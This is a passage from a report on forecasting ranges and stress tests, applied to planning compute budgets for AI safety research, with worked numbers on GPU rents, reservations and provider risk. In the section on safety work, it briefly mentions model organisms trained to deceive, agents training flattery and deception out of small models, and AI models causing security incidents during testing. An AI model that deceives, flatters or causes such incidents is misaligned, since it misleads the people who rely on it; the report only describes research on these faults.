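Suppose the errors two years ahead have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the new gas price forecast is $3. The limits of an 80% range are then $3 × e^(±1.2816 × 0.4), or about $1.80 and $5.01.

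Kaack and colleagues compared this method with three others. All four used only information that would have been available when each outlook came out.

| How the method sets the range | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, with its width taken from past forecast errors | 9 |
| The past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Bell curve, with its width taken from past changes in the quantity | 3 |
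| The past errors themselves, not shifted | 2 |

The researchers scored each method with a measure that gives better scores to ranges that are narrow and close to the actual value. For every quantity, the best of the four methods did significantly better than the EIA's scenarios. This held even when the researchers treated the scenarios generously, as a bell curve whose standard deviation reached as far as the most distant side case.

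The EIA never claimed that its side cases marked the limits of a likely range, but the 14% figure shows how wrong a reader could be in treating them that way. Kaack and colleagues still see a use for scenarios, which show how a result depends on its assumptions, and they recommend publishing both.

The study uses a small sample of about 30 years of outlooks, and neighbouring forecasts share many of the same errors. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, although both the EIA's models and energy markets change. A bell curve may understate the chance of extreme errors. Still, the method did well on data it had not seen, which most planners cannot show for their own ranges.

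Two side results are useful for a base case. Assuming that each quantity would stay at its latest value was more accurate than the reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because several long trends flattened in those years. Correcting for past bias usually made the forecast worse, because an EIA forecast that had often been too high was not necessarily too high the next time. A compute planner whose last base price was too low should therefore probably widen the range rather than just add the shortfall to the next base price.

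In their high-cost case, Social Security's Trustees move every assumption in the same direction, which can make the range too wide as a measure of risk. The EIA moves only a few assumptions in its side cases, which made its range much too narrow. In both, the width of the range depends on how the planner combines the assumptions, and readers can't tell how likely the outer cases are without a separate calculation.

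### Bank stress tests: one severe case with consequences

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession and keep lending. Its scenarios include unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and conditions abroad. It estimates each bank's losses and income under each scenario, then calculates how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

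After the financial crisis, a 2010 law required bank stress tests to use three cases: baseline, adverse and severely adverse. The Federal Reserve first set out how it would design them in a November 2013 policy statement (Federal Reserve, 2019). In 2018 Congress removed the requirement for an adverse case. The Fed's *Regulations LL and YY; Amendments to the Company-Run and Supervisory Stress Test* (2019) then proposed dropping it, on the ground that it provided "limited incremental information". The baseline already described expected conditions, and the severely adverse case described very bad ones. The OCC, another bank regulator, also cut its required scenarios from three to two.

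The argument is sound if the only question is whether a bank would survive, because a bank that passes the severe test would normally pass a milder one of the same kind. A compute team also needs to know things such as what it would postpone if prices rose by half, and it can't learn that from a stress case in which it stops almost everything. The Fed's decision is therefore a poor reason for a compute planner to drop the adverse case.

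A single severe case can also miss some risks. In the 2026 version, interest rates and inflation fall, so it may not expose a bank whose main weakness is rising interest rates.

### How the Fed chooses the severity

The Fed designs its stress tests from published guides rather than from a probability, and it generally makes the test harsher when the economy is strong. In the 2019 test, unemployment rose by more than 6 percentage points to 10% (Federal Reserve, 2019). In the *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (Federal Reserve, 2026), it rises by 5.5 points, from 4.5% to 10%. The rise was larger in 2019 because unemployment started lower.

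In the 2026 scenario, share prices also fall by about 58%, house prices by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The guides give a range for some variables, and the Fed chose values in or near the harshest third, partly because share prices had risen 41% in two years and house prices were 37% higher than five years earlier.

This rule has the opposite effect to BEIS's use of options, which gives a narrow range when markets are calm. The Fed assumes a larger fall after prices have risen, partly to avoid making booms and recessions worse. If the test became easier in good years, banks would hold less capital just before they needed it.

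No rule can guarantee that the severe case is severe enough. In April 2020, about a year after the 2019 test began, the pandemic pushed American unemployment to nearly 15%, which was worse than in the test's scenario. The banks came through, but the comparison is not simple because the peak was short, the government spent heavily to support households and businesses, and other variables were much milder than in the scenario, including house prices, which held up.

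### How a result binds a bank

The results help to set each bank's "stress capital buffer", which is capital it must hold above the basic minimum. A bank that would lose more in the severe case generally needs a larger buffer. If its capital falls into the buffer, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The planner's bad case has less direct consequences in the other three practices.

These consequences also give banks a strong interest in the test's details, and they have long wanted more influence over it. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the Fed's models and inviting comments on them. According to Retail Banker International (2026), the Fed then kept the existing buffers through 2026 and delayed new ones until 2027 so that it could take the comments into account. The 2026 test results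 therefore did not immediately change how much capital the 32 tested banks had to hold.

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September by a vote of six to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. Using two shocks partly restores the variety that a single severe scenario lacks.

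From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging alone would do that if results varied independently from year to year. For three successive results x, y and z, the average moves from (x + y)/2 to (y + z)/2, a change of (z − x)/2. Because z typically differs from x by as much as from y, the average changes by half as much as the single result would.

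This stability also slows the response, since a bank that becomes riskier this year meets only half of the increase at first. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, argued that they would result in a test without credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Banks that know the models in advance could plausibly choose investments that look safe in the models but are not. The Fed's case for publishing the models is also reasonable, since outsiders can't find the mistakes in an unpublished model. The new rules are too recent for their results to settle the question.

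### What a compute planner can copy

Publishing assumptions lets planners learn from a bad result. BEIS printed its method beside its numbers, so anyone can see that its high price for 2021, 74p, was too low because it came from a straight line. A compute planner should likewise record, next to each price, the growth factors for demand and supply, the assumed response to price, and the date of the market data.

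Fixed revision dates prevent a set of cases from going out of date unnoticed, as the British set did. The Trustees' annual report also lists which assumptions have changed since the previous year and how much each change affected the shortfall. This allowed CRFB to attribute 0.35 percentage points of the 2026 increase in the shortfall to lower birth rates.

The same approach works for the compute example. Suppose that at a review the base price for the end of 2028 rises from $2.80 to $3.60. A higher starting price, $3.20 instead of $2.80, adds $0.40. The other $0.40 comes from a new estimate that demand will grow 12.5% more than supply over the remaining period, which raises the price from $3.20 to $3.60 if a + b is 1. Only the second change reflects a new view of the future.

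Scoring old cases takes little work if the planner has saved them, but a two-year plan gives only one result every two years. A planner can learn faster by also writing down, every quarter, an 80% range for the price three months ahead. Over five years, that gives 20 results, of which about four should fall outside the range. If the ranges are as narrow as people's often are in experiments, with a true spread 1.8 times what the planner believes, nine or ten should fall outside. Eight or more misses would be good evidence of overconfidence, since a planner with correct ranges would have that many only about 3% of the time. This assumes that the quarters are independent, which is optimistic. Success at three months also does not guarantee success at two years.

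Planners can also learn more by scoring the drivers separately from the price. If demand and supply both grow twice as fast as a planner expected, the price forecast may still be exactly right, and a planner who checks only the price may miss both errors. The Trustees' depletion date shows that one stable figure can hide large changes elsewhere.

A rule for severity makes it harder to soften a stress case to suit the budget. The obvious rule for compute is a fixed multiple, such as four times the current price, which gives the example's stress price of $11.20. But it has the same fault as BEIS's options, because it produces the mildest stress price when compute is cheap and everyone is relaxed. A rule closer to the Fed's would set the stress price at $11.20 or twice the current price, whichever is higher:

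| Illustrative price at the review | Stress price at four times the current price | Stress price at $11.20 or twice the current price |
|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | $5.60 | $11.20 |
| $2.80 | $11.20 | $11.20 |
| $5.60 | $22.40 | $11.20 |
| $7.00 | $28.00 | $14.00 |

In a glut, the second rule assumes an eightfold price rise, which many people will find absurd at the time. It should probably seem a little less absurd to anyone who remembers how confidently the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling in 2025. New chips gradually reduce the cost of an H100-equivalent hour, so the planner needs to reconsider the $11.20 floor on a set date, perhaps every two years, and not whenever it becomes inconvenient.

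### What does not carry over

Kaack and colleagues considered about 30 years of forecasts a very small sample, and usable compute prices cover only about three years. Even ten years would provide only five non-overlapping two-year periods. A standard deviation estimated from five independent errors is typically wrong by about a third, so a range based on them could easily be much too narrow or too wide.

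Compute planners also lack the Fed's legal powers. The Fed can require banks to hand over detailed accounts, but a research team can't make a neocloud reveal how many of its chips are idle or what its largest customers pay. And a bank has to hold its buffer even if its managers think the scenario is unrealistic, whereas a team that writes its own stress case can ignore it when money is tight, unless a funder or board requires a response.

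The largest difference between compute and Social Security is how quickly conditions can change. The Trustees can count most of the people who will retire in the next 30 years, and births affect the finances only after a long delay. Some drivers of compute prices and availability, such as new memory factories, also change slowly, but demand can change within weeks and an export rule within days. Annual revisions would therefore be too slow for compute, and a steady projection would deserve less trust than one for Social Security.

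Of the four, British gas is the closest match to compute. Buyers can't easily do without it, new supply takes years to build, and a political decision in another country can remove some of it quickly. Its outer case also failed most clearly. The British high price was only about 50% above the central price, while the compute example's adverse price is 100% above its base, so the example is less exposed to the same mistake. But a planner who set the range using options or a calm year's prices could easily repeat it, particularly as compute futures begin to trade and offer a convenient market estimate.

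## How exposed is AI safety work to the price of compute?

A rise in chip rental prices affects safety teams unevenly, because many don't rent chips at market rates. Some use chips their employer already owns, some apply for free time on public machines, and some spend credits from a cloud company. Their exposure also depends on the research, since some experiments need rented chips and others need only paid access to a company's model.

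### What safety researchers use compute for

Researchers evaluate a model by giving it tasks, often hundreds, and grading the answers. If the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, outsiders have to use the developer's service and pay by the token. If the model is open-weight, researchers can instead download it and run it on rented chips. Another model often does the grading, which uses more tokens.

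Research on a model's internals requires access to the values the network computes as it runs, which commercial services don't normally provide. Outside the laboratories, researchers therefore do this work mostly with open-weight models on rented chips. They do the same for work on "model organisms", small models that they deliberately train to show a fault, such as deception, in order to study it.

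AI agents that do safety research need both tokens and chips. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an experiment from August 2026 with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train ten faults, such as flattery and deception, out of small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and comparing scores. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in tokens, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200.

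Based on these figures, working on one fault cost roughly $1,365. Five agents running for 48 hours used $960 in tokens. About 150 methods at half an hour each took 75 H200-hours, or $405 at the $5.40 an hour that Nebius charged from October. Doubling H200 rents would raise the total by 30%, and doubling token prices would raise it by 70%. The estimate omits the chips that scored each trained model, so rent's true share of the cost is higher.

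| Work | Usual way of paying | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a private model | By the token | Longer tasks, repeated attempts |
| Evaluating an open-weight model | By the GPU-hour, or by the token through a hosting company | Larger models |
| Studying a model's internals | By the GPU-hour | Larger models, which need more memory |
| Training models to show a fault | By the GPU-hour, plus tokens for data and grading | More training runs |
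| Running agents that do research | Both | More agents, longer experiments |

Agents could make safety work more sensitive to compute prices, because a team that replaces people with them spends less on salaries and more on tokens and chips. Chen and his co-authors paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The setup favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas. The comparison also covers only faults that a benchmark can measure, so it is weak evidence that agents could replace people in the rest of the field.

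An earlier experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour, but that includes model training as well as tokens. The difference between $22 and $4 therefore doesn't show that agents became cheaper.

### Teams inside AI companies

A safety team at a large laboratory gets a share of the chips that the company owns or leases. The team pays no rent, but the company can't use those chips for anything else. On Matsuoka's figures, one chip of a GB300 system could earn $6.34 an hour from premium tokens. If customers are waiting, using that chip for safety research costs the company this revenue, not just the cost of owning the chip. An internal team can therefore lose chips in a shortage even if the company's bills haven't changed.

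The best-known example is OpenAI, which in July 2023 pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to work on controlling far more capable AI. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work, but disbanded it within a year. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never kept the pledge, that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's total never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has since said that it made the pledge to AI safety in general, not to that team.

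The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and none of what it would buy later. If OpenAI's stock then grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, the rate Dean projected for the world, the pledged chips would have made up about 10% of the total by May 2024 and less than 2% by July 2026. Even so, a team with 1% to 2% in its first year received far less than a fifth of the 2023 stock.

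The refusals came during the shortage of 2023 and early 2024, when H100 prices were near their peak. The timing fits the idea that internal teams lose out when compute is scarce. But critics accused OpenAI of putting product launches ahead of safety, and a company with those priorities might have refused the requests even when chips were cheap.

Internal teams do have access that outside groups can't buy. Chen and his co-authors also had one Claude model improve an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Even with an unlimited compute budget, an outside group would have needed Anthropic's permission to run that experiment.

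### State institutes and public machines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Plans from DSIT, the government's science and technology department, set its budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reports that the autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million. The equivalent American agency gets about $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

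These sums cover compute, salaries and all other expenses, so we can't tell from them how much the institutes could lose if rents doubled. A budget fixed for four years offers little protection against rising rents. AISI's budget is also in pounds, while providers usually price chips in dollars, so a weaker pound would have the same effect on AISI as a rise in rents.

AI companies also donate compute to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits and access. The laboratory can spend the credits only on the companies' own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. The credits would therefore pay for evaluations or research agents, but not for renting chips to study an open-weight model.

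Researchers in Britain can apply for free computing time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that small companies and start-ups also use. The government has committed more than £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030, according to DSIT (2026). The research funder UKRI lists up to £250 million for additional cloud capacity. The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024.

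For people who use free compute, a shortage means queues and rejected applications rather than higher bills. The British government's fund for AI start-ups received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running for a full year, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The fund responded by doubling the AIRR compute available to the start-ups it supports. These figures don't include safety researchers, who draw on the same resource.

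An award in GPU-hours protects its holder from a rise in rental prices. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that companies the fund backs can get up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, one of the AIRR machines. A million hours would be worth $2.8 million at the illustrative price of $2.80 per GPU-hour and $5.6 million at $5.60, but the holder can run the same experiments either way.

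The government takes on the price risk instead. If memory stays expensive, as it does on the worse of Matsuoka's two paths, the same money would buy about a quarter fewer chips in 2029.

### Groups that live on grants

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It can also provide cloud computing and API credits (prepaid access to companies' models), according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. At the launch, the UK government offered up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud credits. The full amount, split evenly among 60 projects, would be about £83,000 each.

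Such credits are worth less than the same amount in cash to a group that could rent elsewhere, because hyperscale clouds list the same chips at several times the cheapest neocloud's price. The credits' face value is also fixed, so they buy fewer hours if AWS raises its rates.

For some groups, the size of the next grant is less certain than the price of compute. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, but the project's page later said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A group that had counted on the second round would have been in more trouble than one whose compute rental costs had doubled.

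Private funding has grown much faster than public funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It also encourages the groups it supports to consider larger compute budgets.

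Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to the research organisation Resolution. Of this, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution plans to buy tokens for AI systems that help with theory, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. The conditional money could cover a rise in the cost of renting compute, if the funder accepts higher prices as a reason to release it. Most small groups have a fixed grant and would have to ask for more if prices rose.

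Fellowships support individual researchers for shorter periods. Both experiments with automated researchers came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the earlier one cost $18,000, which shows roughly what a single ambitious project can use. Fellows who receive a fixed dollar allowance bear the price risk themselves, and they may have only a few months to finish, which is too short to wait for cheaper chips.

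When OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), it said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale compute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but the size of the grants supports it. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, even a £1 million grant spent entirely on compute would rent only about 55 H100s for a year.

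### How fast the need for compute is growing

Evaluators face two opposite cost trends. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks, which test scientific knowledge, mathematics and software engineering. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored highest at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

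A group that tests whether cheap models can now do what last year's best model did will therefore pay less each year, while a group that tests each new leading model will pay more. If each group's test costs $1,000 at first, then after two years the first group would pay between $10 and $40, and the second at least $9,000.

At its upper end, the second trend would raise the cost of the same test to $324,000, which is a good reason not to extend it far. The trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and it starts from very small sums. Among the models that offered the best score for their price on the science benchmark, the median cost about $0.08 to run. The fall in the cost of a fixed score is also uncertain for software engineering, where the data are consistent with no fall. It is easier to believe that leading models are becoming more expensive to run than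 to trust the estimated rate, since some runs of the software benchmark now cost thousands of dollars.

Testing models on difficult tasks can be expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which a model must write a proof that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, and each attempt can cost at most $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five solved problems and the total cost to more than $220,000.

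The 14 successful attempts together cost no more than about $5,400, so nearly all the money was spent on failures. Safety evaluators also have to pay for many failed attempts when they want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network, because a few cheap failures prove little. Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed to show that Astra could solve it.

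Mathematical proofs are an extreme case. Many safety tests consist of short questions that cost a few dollars. Still, ten exercises as expensive as Epoch AI's would use more than a fifth of the American agency's $10 million. Results also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October.

Chen and co-authors expect a similar change in research on faults. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

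For a group that tests the newest models, this growth matters more than the price of a chip-hour. In the illustrative cases, the price halves or doubles in two years, while even the slowest growth that Gundlach and colleagues found would multiply the cost of a test by nine. Their figures already include the fall in token prices, so the amount of computation must have grown even faster than the cost. For a group that repeats the same experiments on the same small model, the rental price is nearly all that matters.

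### Does cheap compute mean more models to test?

If cheaper compute lets more developers train models, evaluators will have more models to test, and their bills could rise even in the favourable case, where the price of compute falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the price halves, the number of models rises by half and each test needs three times as much computation. An evaluator's bill is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 2.25 times what it was.

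Cheaper compute could plausibly lead more companies to offer capable models, but the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen, which suggests that more companies can afford to offer such models, but they measured the cost of running models, not training them. Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass a legal threshold doesn't show the effect of cheaper chips, because all its cases make the same assumptions about chip prices.

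The experience of 2026 suggests that compute prices have only a weak effect on what the leading laboratories train. Rents rose for most of the year, yet Epoch AI's first Erdős results in September covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, one of them not yet released. These companies lease chips for years at a time, so the hourly price in any one month matters little to them. Small developers, who adapt open-weight models on rented chips, probably respond much more. An evaluator who tests only the most advanced models can largely ignore compute prices, but one who also checks modified copies of open-weight models should expect more of them when there is a glut of chips.

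### Donors who own AI shares

Safety groups' funding may also rise and fall with the price of compute. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public may soon give on a large scale. A boom in demand for AI would raise both compute rents and the value of these donors' shares, while a slump would lower both.

For a group with such donors, this partly hedges against high compute prices, but it also means the group gains less in the favourable case. Salaries don't fall with the price of chips, so if the price of compute and the next grant both halve, the group can buy as many hours of compute as before only by halving what it spends on salaries.

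Recent giving offers little evidence either way. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while one-year H100 contracts got cheaper. Its commitments are set to almost triple in 2026, when rents rose. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth mainly to its belief that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its work. Neither explanation depends directly on share prices. But it bases that belief partly on the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue, which also increases demand for chips. Funding and rents could therefore rise together even if no donor owned AI shares.

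Coefficient Giving says that nobody knows how large the expected wave of donations will be or when it will arrive. Donors may be unable to sell their shares for some time after a company goes public, and some will give to other causes.

High rents don't always make AI shareholders richer, either. Neocloud shares fell steeply in 2026 even as most rents rose. Laboratories, unlike neoclouds, pay for compute as well as sell it, so a shortage raises their costs. The effect on donors and on the number of models depends on why the price of compute has changed. The table gives a judgement for four possible causes.

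| Cause of the price change | Price of compute | New models to test | Donors' AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows faster than expected | Up | More | Probably up |
| Supply falls short, for example because of a conflict over Taiwan | Up | Fewer, or later | Probably down |
| Demand slumps | Down | Fewer from laboratories, perhaps more from small developers | Probably down |
| Supply grows faster than expected | Down | More | Up for companies that rent chips, down for those that own many |

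A supply shock is the most dangerous of the four for a grant-funded group, because compute becomes expensive just as its donors have less to give. Donated credits could also shrink in any shortage, since the cloud companies and laboratories that provide them could sell the same computing time to paying customers. State institutes are less exposed. Britain announced its extra £120 million for AISI amid worries about cyberattacks and after AI models had caused security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Those worries could persist even if share prices fell.

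## How do the three cases become a budget for safety work?

A team can turn the three prices into a budget by dividing its money for compute by each price and checking whether the resulting hours cover the work it can't drop. In the illustrative example, whose figures are not forecasts, the research team has $2.8 million for compute over two years, and the work it can't drop needs 400,000 H100-equivalent hours.

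| Illustrative price per hour | Hours the budget buys | Left after must-run work |
|---|---|---|
| $1.40 (favourable) | 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| $2.80 (base) | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| $5.60 (adverse) | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| $8.74 (average of the worst 5% of outcomes) | 320,000 | 80,000 too few |

The plan passes in all three cases but fails at $8.74. Its failure price is $7.00, as in the reverse stress test. The lognormal distribution fitted to the three prices gives about a 4.5% chance that the price will be above $7.00 at the end of 2028.

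These calculations use the end-of-2028 price for every hour, which is roughly right if the team does most of its work late in the plan. A team that buys the same number of hours every month would pay an average of $4.04 an hour on the smooth adverse path and get 693,000 hours, so its chance of failure is well below 4.5%.

A shortage can make the plan fail even if the team can afford the price. Suppose that in the adverse case the team can buy only 350,000 hours, although it has the money for 500,000. It would end the project 50,000 hours short of what its must-run work needs, with $840,000 unspent, and a larger grant would only add to the unspent money.

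### Why the average price gives the wrong number of hours

A funder may ask how many hours the grant will buy on average. The obvious method is to divide the budget by the average price. With weights of 30%, 40% and 30% on the three cases, that price is $3.22, and the answer is about 870,000 hours. But the team should average the hours, not the prices:

0.30 × 2,000,000 + 0.40 × 1,000,000 + 0.30 × 500,000 = 1,150,000

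The first answer is too low by almost a quarter. The team gains a million hours if the price halves but loses only half a million if it doubles, and dividing the budget by the average price doesn't account for this asymmetry. This method underestimates the average number of hours whenever the price is uncertain, because the average of 1/price is then always higher than 1 divided by the average price (Jensen's inequality). The full lognormal distribution gives 1.16 million hours, so the three-point approximation is accurate enough here.

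Still, 1.15 million hours would be a poor figure to promise anyone. More than half of it comes from the favourable case, and the team has about a 60% chance of getting less. The hours gained in the favourable case may also be worth less than the hours lost in the adverse case. If each doubling of compute adds the same value to the research, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the uncertain budget is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed million hours.

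### Reserving the must-run hours

Suppose a provider offers to reserve the 400,000 hours at $3.22 each, 15% above the current price. In 2026, one-year contracts usually cost less per hour than on-demand capacity, so this premium is a cautious assumption, though a small buyer that wants to choose its start date might well pay it. The reservation costs $1.288 million and leaves $1.512 million for other work at the market price.

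| Illustrative price per hour | Total hours, nothing reserved | Total hours, must-run work reserved |
|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | 2,000,000 | 1,480,000 |
| $2.80 | 1,000,000 | 940,000 |
| $5.60 | 500,000 | 670,000 |
| $8.74 | 320,000 | 573,000 |
| Weighted average of the three cases | 1,150,000 | 1,021,000 |

If the provider delivers, the team can now run its must-run work whatever the price of compute. It can also run that work under the 350,000-hour limit, because it already has a contract for its chips, and access to chips in the spring of 2026 depended on having one.

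This protection reduces the hours the team can expect on average by 11%, with nearly all of that loss coming in the favourable case. The market price has only about a 40% chance of ending above $3.22, so the team will probably find that it overpaid. Whoever approves the contract should know this before signing, or they may refuse to renew it just because prices fell.

Reserving everything at $3.22 would give the team 870,000 hours in every case, but the team would not benefit if prices fell. Reserving only the must-run part protects the most important work and leaves more than half of the budget free to buy more compute if prices fall.

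### What these sums leave out

A team that pays in advance risks losing money if its provider fails. Suppose the provider stops after delivering a quarter of the hours, and the team recovers none of what it paid for the rest. The table shows the highest market price at which the team could still afford to replace the missing hours, if it has not yet spent money on other work.

| Illustrative arrangement | Missing hours | Money left | Highest affordable price | Chance of a higher price |
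|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, all paid in advance | 300,000 | $1.512 million | $5.04 | 14% |
| One provider, paid monthly | 300,000 | $2.478 million | $8.26 | 2% |
| Two providers, all paid in advance, one fails | 150,000 | $1.512 million | $10.08 | 1% |

Monthly payment is therefore worth bargaining for, even at a slightly higher rate. If the team has to pay one provider in advance, the contract makes the must-run work safer against price rises only if the provider's chance of failing is less than about one in three. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a five-year default risk that works out to roughly 35% over two years, if the risk is constant. The true chance is probably lower, and providers are most likely to fail after rents have dropped, when replacement hours are cheap. Even so, a small team should avoid paying a heavily indebted neocloud a year's rent in advance.

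Obsolescence is a slower problem. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the interval between chip generations at 18 to 24 months, so a better chip will probably arrive during a two-year contract. The team would keep its reserved hours, but the models it wants to study in 2028 may need more memory than the reserved machines have. The team could reserve one year at a time or ask for the right to switch to newer chips at a fixed conversion rate.

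Projects also start late, which can leave reserved hours unused. If the team uses only 80% of its reserved hours, each hour it uses costs $4.03 instead of $3.22. It might recover some of the loss by subletting the rest, if the contract allows that. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, describes how the broker Ornn passes spare capacity to young companies that will pay for short contracts.

Some machines may also do less work in an hour than others. The AI news site Transformer cites research by Silicon Data in which the performance of rented Nvidia chips varied by as much as 38%. If the reserved machines are 20% slower than expected, the must-run work needs 500,000 hours, and the reservation covers only four-fifths of it. A day of test runs before signing would reveal most of any shortfall in speed.

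### From the sums to a plan

The cheapest protection is to cut must-run work, which requires no premium. If the team can reduce it from 400,000 hours to 300,000, the failure price rises from $7.00 to $9.33, and the chance that the price exceeds that level falls from 4.5% to 1.3%. The plan would also fit within the 350,000-hour limit.

Teams tend to call too much of their work essential. To check, a team can ask what would happen if a piece of work finished a year late. A safety test that informs the release of a particular model would be nearly worthless by then, whereas a study of how an older open-weight model represents facts could usually wait. The team can then rank the remaining work by how much it expects to learn per hour of compute, so that one large experiment doesn't displace five small ones from which it would learn more.

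With the must-run hours reserved, the totals for the three cases show where to draw the lines:

| Priority | Illustrative hours | Running total | When the team can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-run | 400,000 | 400,000 | At any price, if the provider delivers |
| High | 270,000 | 670,000 | At $5.60 or less |
| Medium | 270,000 | 940,000 | At $2.80 or less |
| Low | 540,000 | 1,480,000 | At $1.40 or less |

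At the stress price of $11.20, the team could still do the must-run work and half of the high-priority work. Low-priority projects need some preparation too, because a team with no experiments ready could not use a glut of compute.

A team can reserve less compute if it does some of its must-run work early. On the smooth adverse path, the price averages $3.06 in the first half of 2027. A team that finished its must-run work in those six months would pay $1.22 million for it on demand, less than the $1.288 million reservation, and would face much less risk from later shortages. It would need about 91 H100s, or 37 B200s, running continuously. Tests of unreleased models can't be moved earlier, so a team of evaluators has more reason to reserve than a team that studies existing models.

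The contingency is money that the team holds back until it knows that the must-run work is safe. If it pays its provider monthly, its main exposure is having to replace undelivered hours at a higher price. At the start, covering this up to the adverse price takes:

400,000 × ($5.60 − $3.22) = $952,000

That is a third of the budget, but each hour the provider delivers releases $2.38 of it for other work. Meanwhile the team can spend $560,000, enough for 200,000 hours at $2.80. Splitting the reservation between two providers halves the contingency if the team is willing to assume that they won't both fail. However, money released later buys fewer hours if rents have risen, and some funders require grantees to spend grants by a fixed date. The team should settle any such deadline before it accepts the grant.

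The team changes the plan once two of the three signposts have pointed the same way for two quarters. If they point towards the adverse case, the team starts no more medium-priority work and tries to reserve the high-priority hours.

A team that reserves compute at the end of 2027 on the adverse path shouldn't expect to save money. The price by then is $3.96, so a reservation at a 15% premium costs $4.55, while the planner's updated average price for the end of 2028 is $4.56. Reserving therefore costs about the same as waiting, on average, and the team gains only certainty. That certainty is probably worth having for high-priority work but probably not for medium-priority work.

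If the signposts point towards the favourable case, the team should sign no new long contracts and begin preparing its low-priority work. But it should keep the contingency, because falling rents make its provider more likely to fail.

### Owning chips, public machines and credits

A team that owns its chips doesn't have to budget for rental prices. In November 2026 an American buyer paid between $770,000 and $1.2 million for a server with eight B300s. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does in the example, the server provides 350,000 H100-equivalent hours over two years of continuous use. With about $50,000 for electricity and operations, each of those hours costs between $2.34 and $3.56, before counting any money from reselling the server.

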